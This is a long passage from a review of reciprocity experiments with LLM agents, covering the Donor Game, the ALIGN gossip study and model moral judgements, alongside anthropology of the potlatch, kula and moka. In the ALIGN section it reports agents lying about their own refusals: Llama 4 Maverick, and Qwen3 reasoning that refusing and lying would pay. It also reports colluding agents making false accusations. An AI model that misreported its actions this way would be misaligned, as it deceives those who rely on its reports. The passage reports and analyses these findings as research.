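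A control with random survival would separate the two. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran one in a different setting, where twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents with rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in one that charged for long answers. When the program removed and copied agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it was about half as large as the one under selection for accuracy. A similar drift in the Donor Game could explain much of Claude's improvement.

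Each population also contained only one model. A Claude strategy that shares well with other Claude agents might lose heavily to GPT-4o agents that give 6 per cent, much as Llama lost to GPT-5.2 and Claude in the bill-splitting game. Companies and individuals will choose different models for their agents, so results from mixed populations would be a better guide to real markets.

### What the agents knew and wanted

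The prompt told every agent to maximise its own units and said that the best-performing half would survive. GPT-4o's low giving may therefore reflect obedience as much as distrust. The two goals can also conflict, because an agent can become rich in a generous society and still finish outside the top half, and every unit it gives adds two units to a rival. Claude's giving under these instructions is evidence of strategic reciprocity at most. Detecting strong reciprocity would have required a round that agents knew was the last.

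*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* objects that Vallinder and Hughes tested a game with a finite number of rounds. It proves that when players know the number of rounds, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for everyone to withhold in every round. On this view, GPT-4o was correct to withhold and Claude was mistaken to give, even though giving was profitable.

The proof doesn't quite apply, because Vallinder and Hughes never told the agents how long the game would last. An agent that gives 1 unit now may receive 2 in the next round, so if others reliably refuse to give to agents who have refused, giving is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. The late Claude strategies also suggest that the agents weren't reasoning backward from round twelve. One includes a change of policy at round 15, and another raises gifts in the "final 14% of rounds", where backward induction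 would reduce them to zero. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing, so GPT-4o's agents had no reason to give more once they expected little from each other.

### Newer models in related games

The closest tests of newer models use a different game from the Donor Game. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These types then competed in simulated populations of twelve, and successful types spread until only one was left.

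With four agents of each type and no errors, the cooperative type won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type narrowly led in the other two. The cooperative type did best with GPT-5.4 Mini, winning 70 per cent of simulations when the model criticised and revised its own strategies. In the Donor Game, by contrast, OpenAI's model came last. Cooperation lost most of this advantage when aggressive agents made up eight of the twelve starting agents and one move in ten went wrong at random. The aggressive type then won 52 to 77 per cent of simulations, compared with the 67 per cent expected from its starting share alone.

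This experiment concerns direct reciprocity, the researcher told the models which attitude to adopt, and no agent rewrote its predecessors' advice. GPT-5.4 Mini's result therefore doesn't show how generously its agents would treat strangers, or whether their generosity would grow over generations.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used much larger populations. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote either selfish or public-spirited strategies for three group games, and 512 simulated users copied the choices of peers who earned higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and left everyone worse off. In the public goods game, each contributed unit doubles and the group shares it equally, so the contributor gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

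Players in these games saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. A player who stopped contributing therefore hurt contributors and free riders alike. In the Donor Game, the trace let agents single out a stingy recipient, so the collapse in large groups doesn't contradict Claude's earlier success. Running the same populations with names and individual records would test whether reputation still sustains giving among the newer models.

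## Gossip and judgement: how agents decide who deserves help

In the Donor Game, a program gave each donor a record of how the recipient had recently treated others. Agents from different companies may have no such program, in which case they can learn about strangers only from each other. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tests whether gossip is enough. In its system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), an agent sees only its own dealings and a public log of messages from other agents.

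### From one refusal to the next

The main test is a donation game in which the donor can give up 1 unit to bring the recipient 5. Nine copies of a model play 36 rounds, one pair per round, so every pair meets exactly once. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, so each is the donor about four times.

An agent makes its decisions through two modules, which are separate prompts to the same model. The action module decides whether the agent gives. The gossip module writes a public message about a donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. After each meeting, each agent writes a short reflection on how to serve its own interests, which the program stores in that agent's private memory.

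Suppose an agent called Max refuses to give to Luke:

1. Luke's gossip module receives Max's choice, Luke's memory and the public log. It picks a tone, perhaps criticism, and writes fewer than 150 words about Max.
2. The program adds the message to the log, where it stays for the rest of the game.
3. Max's next turn is as a recipient. The donor is Kate, who has never met Max. Kate's action module receives Max's name, Kate's memory and the log, including Luke's message.
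4. If Kate refuses, Kate saves 1 unit and Max misses out on 5. Max's earlier refusal saved only 1.

Playing Luke in one recorded game, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode condemned Max's repeated refusals as harmful to the community and gave deterrence as its reason for choosing criticism.

### When gossip makes giving worthwhile

The theory behind ALIGN consists of four propositions about subgame-perfect equilibria among selfish players:

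| What players observe | Length of the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Known last round | Everyone always refuses |
| Only their own dealings | Endless | Everyone always refuses |
| Everyone's actions | Endless | Giving can last if δ ≥ c/b |
| Recipients' public reports | Endless | Giving can last if δ ≥ c/b |

The threshold is the same as in direct reciprocity, although the sum behind it differs slightly because roles alternate. A donor who gives today receives next time, then gives again, and so on:

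−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on, so giving is at least as good as refusing when δb ≥ c. With these payoffs, δ must be at least 0.2.

The proof for gossip has a gap. In the proof, donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported for refusing, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. If Max has been reported and Kate refuses Max, Max reports Kate, and later donors refuse her. If Kate is patient, she would do better to help Max, losing 1 unit but keeping a clean record, so the threat to refuse Max isn't credible. Image scoring has the same flaw, which the leading eight norms avoid.

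The claim about private observation also seems to conflict with an older result. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gave an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only its own experience. Under contagious punishment, a player whose partner defects starts defecting against every later partner. Those partners do the same, and the defection spreads until it reaches the player who started it. A selfish player who foresees this may prefer to cooperate.

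One weakness of contagion is that a player who suffers a defection may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that contagious punishment can still work without excessive patience and can survive small amounts of noise. In experiments with people, Camera and Casari found that anonymous groups can sustain cooperation, but participants mostly punished selectively. People may therefore not rely on contagion even where it would work.

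The two results differ because the proof in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* assumes that other agents' choices depend only on public information. Luke's private memory of Max's refusal therefore can't change how Luke treats anyone else. Without that assumption, Luke could refuse Kate, and Kate could then refuse Max, so banning second meetings doesn't by itself rule out contagion. But an endless game with no repeat meetings needs endless players, and in a very large population the refusals might take too long to return to Max. The proposition therefore holds for agents that ignore private experience when they deal with strangers, but not for private observation in general. ALIGN's own agents have their private experience in the prompt.

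### What eight models did

The researchers told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely and set δ at 0.99. They ran each condition five times, with and without gossip. In two further conditions, recipients could publish only a 1 or a 0. The agents either shared an agreed meaning for these signals (1 for approval, 0 for a warning) or had none. The table gives the percentage of donors who gave:

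| Model | No gossip | Gossip | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 47 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 100 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 99 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 19 |

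Gossip increased giving in all eight models, and six of them never gave without it. In the condition without gossip, the prompt told donors that nobody else would learn what they did, so a selfish agent had no obvious reason to give. When the prompt announced a last round, what the researchers call reasoning models almost always refused to give, while some chat models kept giving.

The effect of gossip varied with the game. In a version where both agents in a pair could give at the same time, gossip raised Llama's rate of giving only from 0 to 17 per cent and Gemini's from 5 to 23. GPT-4o Mini already gave 91 per cent of the time in this version without gossip. The researchers also built a market in which sellers chose between good products and cheap ones, and buyers could post reviews. Reviews raised the share of good products from 11 to 99 per cent with DeepSeek Reasoner, but only from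 0 to 13 with GPT-4o Mini.

The researchers conclude that a 1 or a 0 can't replace open-ended gossip, because four models gave less with these signals than with gossip, even when the signals had an agreed meaning. But with five runs in each condition, none of the four drops clearly exceeds chance variation, and DeepSeek's chat model gave slightly more with the signals. Removing the agreed meaning had a much larger effect. So most of the benefit may come from a shared understanding of what counts as a bad report, and less from the richer language.

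### Free riders and false reports

To test how the agents treat a free rider, the researchers added one that always refused to give and never posted a message. The others gave to it less often as reports of its refusals accumulated. However, its silence made the test easier, because agents could punish it without risking their own reputations, whereas an ordinary recipient can report a donor who refuses.

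In a harder test, two colluding agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The researchers attribute this to agents checking public reports against their own experience. That experience must have been limited, since no agent met the same partner twice.

Letting donors describe their own actions did more damage. Recipients could still contradict them, but giving fell from 94 to 15 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73 to 22 for Kimi K2 and from 69 to 0 for Qwen3. Only 15 per cent of Llama's reports were truthful, which matches its rate of giving, so it probably claimed to have given almost every time it refused. In one first-round decision, Qwen3 reasoned that nobody had a record yet, and that refusing and lying about it would save 1 unit at little risk. The other five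 models still gave at least 71 per cent of the time.

Some false messages look more like errors than lies, because the senders had nothing to gain from them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating just after that donor had refused, and Qwen3 condemned a donor who had given.

### What models call good conduct

An agent that gossips must also decide what deserves praise. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people as onlookers. Each of their 43,200 prompts describes one person helping another or refusing to, and gives the model an earlier opinion of the second person, good or bad. The model then calls the first person "good" or "bad".

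The share of "good" answers in each of four cases gives a model's norm. The first four rows of this table show standard norms from the theory, and the others show how often nine of the models answered "good", in per cent:

| Norm or model | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
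| Stern judging | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shunning | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 25.0 | 97.0 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
| Grok 2 | 100 | 0 | 72.3 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1 | 0 | 46.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 |
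| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 83.5 |

The models largely agree about how to treat good people, except for Llama 2 7B, which approves of nearly everything. They disagree most about refusing to help a bad person, as Kate refuses Max (last column). Claude 3.5 Haiku usually condemns such a refusal, as image scoring does. Llama 3.3 70B usually approves of it and disapproves of helping a bad person, which puts it close to stern judging. Among the twelve other models, approval of refusing a bad person ranged from 1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 70 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer and larger versions of a model have tended to move from image scoring towards simple standing, with exceptions in the Llama and Gemma families.

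The results behind these averages depended strongly on the story. Approval of refusing a bad person was almost 40 per cent lower when the prompt described a concrete need and spelled out the costs than when it mentioned only a vague request for help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge on so little information, especially when someone had refused to help, so its 62.1 per cent covers only the cases it judged.

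Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who play the donation game and adopt one model's verdicts as their own. Each person always gives, never gives or gives only to people in good standing, and people tend to copy whoever earns more. With a benefit five times the cost and everyone sharing the same opinion of each person, the norms produced these rates of giving:

- Stern judging: 96 per cent
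- Simple standing: about 75 per cent
- Image scoring: about 51 per cent
- Shunning: about 24 per cent

Shunning does badly because anyone who meets a bad person gets a bad reputation, whatever they do. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose norm came close to the maximum.

When people judge each other privately, Llama 3.3 70B's norm produces almost no giving, while norms close to image scoring still sustain a moderate amount. Suppose Kate thinks Max is bad but Luke thinks Max is good. Kate refuses to help Max, so under stern judging Luke now thinks Kate is bad. Luke then refuses to help Kate, and anyone who still thinks Kate is good will think Luke is bad. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so disagreements about Max can't spread this way.

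The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and fully accepts its opinion, so its results are better for comparing norms than for predicting how AI advice will affect human cooperation. The same study also shows that giving a model a cooperative goal may help little. When the researchers told four models that the aim was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which sustains less giving than simple standing where reputations are public. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing to help someone with a bad reputation fell from 70 to 44 per cent.

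### One bad player in a group of three

Refusing a single recipient harms only that recipient, but withholding from a group also harms its good members. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* studies this problem in a three-player public goods game where each player can pay 1 unit into the pot. If the pot doubles, each player gains 1 when everyone pays. When only two pay, the free rider gains 1.33 and the payers gain 0.33 each.

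The researchers searched all 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy. In 128 of them, cooperation stayed high and stable even when the pot grew by only a tenth. All 128 require players to pay when both others are good, and allow a good player to withhold when exactly one is bad. They vary in how they treat two bad players, because stability depends on the first free rider gaining nothing, and free riders are rare in a cooperative population and seldom end up in the same group.

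GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each possible action 50 times under each of three prompts. When the prompt contained only the game and the players' reputations, both models approved of paying and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much like image scoring. A second prompt added a summary of the leading eight, and a third added an explanation that the goal was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding can be acceptable. Both additions made the models approve of withholding more often, mainly when both other players had bad reputations. When only one did, the models approved of withholding in only a minority of runs.

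Under the researchers' theory, this is too forgiving. But when a model withholds, the remaining good player loses exactly as much as the free rider. The models may have been reluctant to punish an innocent player, which is morally defensible even if it leaves cooperation open to exploitation.

### A held norm or a supplied rule?

ALIGN's prompts set up much of the gossip. They require a message from every recipient, suggest using the log to judge whether the donor is trustworthy, and warn donors that the message may affect how others treat them. They also include a hint about how to find an equilibrium, although six of the eight models gave as much or more without it. But the agents themselves added the ideas that a refusal deserves criticism and that donors should refuse anyone with a bad record, which the prompts never state.

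Words such as "praise" and "criticism" already have a meaning that all copies of the model share, probably learned from training text. When signals had no agreed meaning, o4-mini gave only 20 per cent of the time, and in one case it reasoned that an uninterpreted signal couldn't enforce reciprocity. The researchers acknowledge that the cooperation may depend partly on assumptions learned in training.

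A model can know what a community praises and still be unwilling to do it. Six of the eight models gave nothing when nobody would hear about it, so their giving under gossip is best described as strategic reciprocity. GPT-4o Mini gave more than a third of the time without gossip, but it also gave 99 per cent of the time when the signals meant nothing. This suggests that its giving came more from a general readiness to give than from a judgement about who deserved help.

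Criticism of defectors is limited evidence that agents hold a norm, even though the critic will never meet the defector again, because the prompt required the messages and agents gave up nothing to send them. In the version where both agents could give, well under half of the messages about a defection were negative in tone. It would be much stronger evidence if an agent gave up some of its own resources to warn strangers.

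Even when agents hold a norm, other models may not share it. ALIGN's main tests used copies of a single model, which should easily agree on what a refusal means. If Kate ran on Llama 3.3 70B and the onlookers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kate would probably consider refusing Max justified, but the onlookers would probably mark Kate down for it.

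## Gifts that create debts and rank: the potlatch and agent societies

In the Donor Game and the gossip experiments, a gift could only help the agent that received it. Among people, a gift can also put the receiver in debt, and a gift too large to repay can lower the receiver's standing. The classic study of such gifts is *The Gift* (Mauss, 1966), an English edition of an essay that the French sociologist Marcel Mauss published in 1925. Mauss compared records from Polynesia, Melanesia and the northwest coast of North America, and concluded that gifts there looked voluntary but carried three obligations:

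- **To give.** A chief who never holds a feast loses authority, and leaving somebody off the guest list can start a feud.
- **To receive.** Refusing a gift means refusing friendship, or admitting that one could not repay it.
- **To repay.** The receiver must later return something of equal or greater value, or lose face.

Time has to pass between a gift and its return, since nobody can repay a feast on the same evening. Mauss therefore argued that every gift involves credit, and that barter came later, when people removed the delay. Until the return arrives, the giver has a claim on the receiver. If the return is worth more than the original gift, the first giver becomes the debtor.

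### The potlatch, move by move

The potlatch is a ceremonial feast of the Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, including the Haida, Tlingit, Tsimshian and Kwakwaka'wakw (Mauss's "Kwakiutl"). Families use it to pass on names and titles, mark births and deaths, and affirm rights to fishing and hunting grounds. Canada banned it from the 1880s until 1951, but families hold potlatches openly today. In the competitive form that Mauss emphasised, it went roughly like this:

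1. A chief collected blankets, food, fish oil and other goods, and invited other clans to mark an occasion such as a son's new name.
2. The guests sat in order of rank, ate, watched the dances and received gifts. Their presence gave public recognition to the new name or title.
3. The guests had to accept the gifts and praise them. By accepting, they took up a challenge to do as well themselves.
4. At a later potlatch, a guest chief returned the gifts with interest. Mauss puts the usual rate at 30 to 100 per cent a year, so 100 blankets called for 130 to 200 a year later.
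5. A chief who couldn't match the gifts lost face. A host could raise the stakes by burning blankets, or by breaking a "copper", a valuable shield-shaped plate, and throwing it into the sea. The rival then had to destroy as much.

Some chiefs could refuse a gift. Mauss describes a Kwakiutl feast at which a chief who considered himself superior turned down a spoonful of fat and fetched his copper to "extinguish the fire". He then had to give a feast of his own, so only someone who could outspend the host could refuse.

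Followers also took part in the exchange. A follower who received one blanket from a chief for a service gave back two when the chief's family held a wedding or an initiation. The chief later gave the follower goods that rival clans had repaid.

### Kula and moka

The kula ring links islands off the eastern end of New Guinea, including the Trobriands. Shell necklaces travel around the ring in one direction and shell armbands in the other. A visitor receives a necklace from a host without haggling. When the host later sails to the visitor's island, the visitor gives him an armband of similar worth. Neither keeps a piece for long, because each has another partner further along the ring to give it to. *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society* (Diau, 2025) describes how participants must protect their reputations by making good returns over time. Since returns are roughly equal,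 a man gains renown from the partners and famous pieces he attracts.

Returns escalate in moka, a gift exchange system of the people around Mount Hagen in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. A man gives pigs or shells to a partner, who later gives back more than he received. The surplus earns the partner prestige, and the first man must then give even more or fall behind. The reciprocity slope in moka is therefore above 1, whereas workers in the wage experiments returned at most about as much as they were given. If each return is 50% larger than the last gift, a series that starts with 10 pigs reaches 384 at the tenth gift. No herd can grow that fast, so a man needs pigs from relatives and other partners, and the series stops when one side can't raise any more.

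The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins sorted reciprocity into three types according to social distance. In generalized reciprocity, typical of close kin, the giver keeps no account and sets no date for a return. Balanced reciprocity requires a return of similar value within a limited time, as in the kula. Negative reciprocity, most common between strangers, means trying to get more than one gives, by haggling, cheating or theft. The potlatch and moka fit this scheme poorly, because rivals in them compete to give more.

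### Disputes over Mauss

Mauss's explanation of why people repay gifts relies heavily on a statement by a Maori man, Tamati Ranaipiri. Suppose you give me a valuable object, I pass it to a third person, and that person later gives me something in return. Ranaipiri said that I must give this second object to you, because it is the *hau* of your gift, and that I might fall ill or die if I kept it. Mauss took *hau* to be a spirit that ties the gift to its giver and pursues whoever holds it.

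Mauss admitted that the third person's role was obscure, but Sahlins argued that it was the point of the story. On his reading, *hau* means something like the yield on a gift, which can appear only after the receiver has passed the gift on to the third person. Keeping the yield would then be wrong because it would mean profiting from somebody else's property, whether or not a spirit enforces the rule. This reading explains more of the text than Mauss's, but not the threat of illness.

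Alain Testart critiques the "obligation to reciprocate" itself in James and Allen's *Marcel Mauss* (1998). Mauss mentions very different penalties for failing to repay, including loss of face, war and, among the Kwakiutl, Haida and Tsimshian, enslavement for debt. If a creditor could really enslave a defaulter, the transfer was closer to a loan than to gift exchange, in which nothing compels the receiver to repay. A receiver who risks only loss of face is free to default and accept a worse reputation, as in indirect reciprocity.

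The most important dispute for a theory of competitive giving is over whether the rivalry was typical. Most detailed knowledge of the potlatch comes from the Kwakwaka'wakw around Fort Rupert, on Vancouver Island, between 1849 and 1925. Epidemics had killed much of the population, leaving more titles than nobles to claim them. Commoners began to compete for these titles by holding potlatches, and nobles gave more to stay ahead. At the same time, traders brought in cheap manufactured blankets, and coppers became much more common after colonisation.

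These conditions probably made the contests larger and more aggressive. But the potlatch may be older than colonial trade, since archaeological finds in Alaska suggest that people held similar feasts about a thousand years ago. These finds give little evidence of whether hosts tried to ruin each other. The evidence linking giving to public recognition is therefore much broader than the evidence for burning blankets, and Mauss distinguished four forms of potlatch among neighbouring peoples.

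### Giving as a signal of wealth

Costly signalling, an idea from economics and biology, offers a reason for giving so much. Guests can't see how rich a host is, but they can see a gift that a poorer host could not afford. Suppose that a family gains 8 units of benefit, through allies and marriages, if others believe it is rich. Giving away a blanket costs a rich family 0.1 units and a poor one 0.3, because the poor family has to go without food or borrow. If guests took each gift as proof of wealth, the families would gain or lose as follows:

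| Blankets given | Rich family | Poor family |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| 40 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 − 12 = −4 |
| 100 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 30 = −22 |

Both families would gain from giving 10 blankets, so a gift of that size doesn't show that the giver is rich. To show that, the gift must exceed 8/0.3, or about 27 blankets, to deter the poor family, and stay below 8/0.1, or 80 blankets, to be worthwhile for the rich one. A gift of 40 is convincing because it falls within this range, where only the rich family gains.

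By the same arithmetic, colonial conditions could have made potlatch gifts larger without changing what people valued. If cheap imports halve the cost of giving a blanket, the smallest convincing gift doubles to about 53 blankets. If vacant titles also raise the benefit of looking rich from 8 to 12, the smallest convincing gift rises to 12/0.15 = 80 blankets, three times the original figure.

Signalling explains the destruction of wealth particularly well. Giving blankets away is partly an investment if the host expects a return with interest, but burning them brings no repayment. Mauss writes that people sometimes destroyed wealth to show that they wanted nothing in return. But signalling doesn't explain why guests must repay a gift, since they could learn that the host is rich and go home. That obligation needs a separate explanation, such as the reputation guests lose if they default.

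### When people refuse a generous offer

If gifts create debts, some people should turn down generous ones. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports evidence of this from ultimatum games played in small-scale societies on several continents. The sum to be divided was worth a day or two's wages, and a refused offer left both players with nothing. In most places, the players did not know whom they were playing with.

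| Society | Average offer | Refusals, all offers | Refusals, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Hadza (Tanzania, two samples) | 40% and 27% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

The Hadza mostly refused low offers, as students in rich countries do. But most of the offers the Au and Gnau refused were above 20 per cent, and both groups refused offers of more than half about as often as unfair ones. A player who cares only about money would accept any of these offers, and a player who resents unfair treatment has no obvious reason to refuse more than half.

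Henrich and colleagues attribute the refusals to local gift-giving customs. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting even an unrequested gift commits the receiver to repay it whenever the giver chooses, and accepting a large one puts the receiver in a subordinate position. Although nobody could have collected such a debt in an anonymous game, they suggest that a very generous offer made players as anxious as an unsolicited gift would in everyday life.

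This fits what ethnographers had recorded about the region, but the experiment did not test the explanation separately. Researchers could test it by having some of the generous offers come from a lottery. If people accepted 70 per cent from a lottery but refused it from a neighbour, fear of debt would be the likely reason. The result also qualifies Mauss's obligation to receive. A chief who refused a gift in public could lose face, while an anonymous player could refuse without anyone knowing.

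### A society of three agents

The agent experiment closest to these systems tests a different theory, the sociologist George Homans' 1958 proposal that people treat social life as an exchange of rewards and costs. In his account, for example, people repeat what has brought them rewards and respond with anger to an unexpected loss. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) tested six such propositions on three agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

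Each agent started with 5 units of each of three resources, A, B and C, and received 15 more of its own resource in every round. A single unit was worth 1 point, a pair of different resources 4, and a full set of three 9. In each of ten rounds, the agents first negotiated in public, then decided privately and simultaneously what to hand over, and they were free to break their agreements. Each agent then learned what the others had done and updated its "affinity" rating of the other two, from 1 (strong negative feelings) to 5 (deep trust).

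These payoffs make generosity very productive. A spare unit of A is worth 1 point to its owner, but 5 to an agent that has a B and a C and needs an A to complete the set. An agent that never traded would finish with 195 points, while three agents that shared everything equally would finish with 495 each. Agents told to seek mutual benefit averaged 343 points, achieving about half of the possible gain from trade. Agents told to look after themselves averaged 300, achieving about a third.

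Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents' behaviour matches Homans's propositions and resembles that of humans. However, the prompts already contained much of the behaviour they reported:

| Result | Related guidance in the prompts |
|---|---|
| The median value exchanged rose from 3.83 in the opening phase to 6.00 in the middle phase | Begin with small trades and build trust gradually |
| After small, medium and large breaches of an agreement, later exchange fell by 33, 65 and 97 per cent | Limit trade to 1 or 2 units with a partner that breaks an agreement, and stop after repeated failures |
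| In an illustrative run, affinity fell and agents broke more agreements in the last rounds | Betrayal is more common near the end, and reputation has no effect after the game |
| Agents accepted 70 per cent of proposals when a resource was scarce and 23 per cent when it was abundant | Aim for balanced sets of A, B and C |

The instructions for affinity are even more direct, listing a "Spontaneous high-value gift (unrequested)" as a reason to upgrade a relationship. An agent that rates a partner more highly after such a gift may only be following this instruction. The experiment therefore can't show that gifts by themselves create goodwill among agents, let alone a debt. To test this, an experimenter would have to delete the list of reasons and compare ratings after a gift with ratings after an ordinary trade of the same value.

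The prompts don't determine everything the models do. They set a limit on trade after a broken agreement, but the models cut back by very different amounts. After small, medium and large breaches, GPT-4o reduced its exchanges by only 5, 6 and 20 per cent, while OLMo 2, an open model, reduced its exchanges by 14, 14 and 47 per cent. GPT-4o also accepted more proposals when a resource was fairly plentiful than when it was scarce, which is hard to reconcile with Homans's claim that a reward loses value as people receive more of it.

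The researchers also had three graduate students each play with two agents that withheld everything they had promised in round ten. Trade resumed afterwards, as it did when an agent took the student's place. With only three participants, this is weak evidence that the agents behave like people. The payoffs alone gave everyone a strong reason to resume trading, since nobody could complete many sets without the others.

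Even without the scripted responses, this society would be poorly suited to studying the potlatch. Every agent had the same income, so a large gift could not show that the giver was richer than the others. Affinity was one agent's private opinion of another, and a high rating gave the rated agent no title or authority.

### Culture supplied in a prompt

Researchers can also study gift customs by describing a society to a model and asking it to act as a member. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, did this with "synthetic cultural agents". A program searched the web for material on a society, a language model turned it into a cultural profile, and GPT-3.5 answered as a representative member. The six societies included the Hadza, Tsimané and Aché but not the Au or Gnau, so the experiment doesn't test the clearest human case of refused generosity.

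The agents nevertheless refused many generous offers in the ultimatum game. The researchers asked each agent about offers from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10, and repeated each question 100 times. Refusals of a 60 per cent offer ranged from 27 in 100 for the synthetic Machiguenga to 56 in 100 for the synthetic Yanomami. The reasons the agents gave were not necessarily about debt. One synthetic Hadza agent objected that receiving more than the proposer would conflict with its society's belief in equality.

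González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents qualitatively resemble the people they represent, although they refuse more offers. The human Aché and Tsimané refused no offers, but their synthetic counterparts refused an equal split 39% and 41% of the time, respectively. The researchers suggest that newer information about these societies, such as their closer contact with markets, may account for some of the difference.

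A simpler explanation is that the agents tended to answer "no". In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, the researchers asked whether the agent accepted each proposed division. The synthetic Aché accepted 13 of 1,100 proposals. They rejected giving nothing 97 times in 100, and rejected both an equal split and giving everything away all 100 times. No consistent view about sharing would produce these answers, so a refusal in the ultimatum game may not reflect a view about gifts either.

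The method could still test the Au and Gnau explanation. One profile could describe how gifts create debts in those societies, and an otherwise identical profile could omit that description. If agents refused large offers only with the first profile, that would show the model can apply a described custom to a new situation, though it wouldn't have developed the custom itself.

### Real goods, but few gifts

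In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded physical goods for 69 Anthropic employees, who each had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent then negotiated on Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

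These were priced trades, so payment left neither side in debt. The nearest thing to a gift was a free day with an employee's dog, which her agent offered and another employee's agent accepted. The two employees then kept the appointment. Any obligation this favour created would presumably fall on the employee who enjoyed the day, even though an agent had accepted it. One participant told Claude that he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler, so an agent's generosity could raise its owner's standing even if the agents had no ranks.

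Bargaining ability had a clearer effect than generosity. In parallel trial markets, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $2.68 more on average than those running on the smaller Haiku 4.5, and bought them for $2.45 less. The people Haiku represented rated their deals as no less fair.

### Signs of giving for rank

Neither these three experiments nor the Donor Game was designed to test whether agents give to gain status. In the Donor Game, a reputation for generosity could bring an agent more gifts, but the richest agents survived. Diau proposes agents that remember each partner, track the balance of favours and give less when a partner exploits them. Such agents could recognise a debt, and Diau expects repeated exchange to produce lasting differences in power, but the proposal includes no simulation.

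The human cases suggest four signs to look for, each of which could also have a duller cause:

| Sign | What to measure | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rising returns | Whether each return exceeds the last gift when the payoffs don't reward larger gifts | A habit of adding to the last number in the prompt |
| Visible waste | Points destroyed in front of rivals, compared with points destroyed unseen | Confusion about the rules |
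| Refused gifts | Refusals of a free gift from another agent, compared with the same amount from a lottery | A tendency to answer "no", or suspicion of a trick |
| Rank that follows giving | Whether onlookers defer to the biggest giver over an equally rich agent that gives less | Hope of receiving the next gift |

The last sign is the most important, because the first three could occur without anyone gaining status. Onlookers would have to give something up in deferring, such as by letting the biggest giver choose first from a scarce resource. The deference would also have to come from the agents' own decisions, since ranking generous agents higher in the prompt would repeat the problem with the affinity ratings.

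An experiment on signalling would also need agents with unequal wealth that the others can't see. Giving would have to harm a poor agent more than a rich one, which it doesn't if wealth is only a score. An experimenter could charge every agent a fee to stay in the game, so that a poor agent that gave away too much would have to leave.

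## Reciprocity that harms outsiders: price collusion and favours

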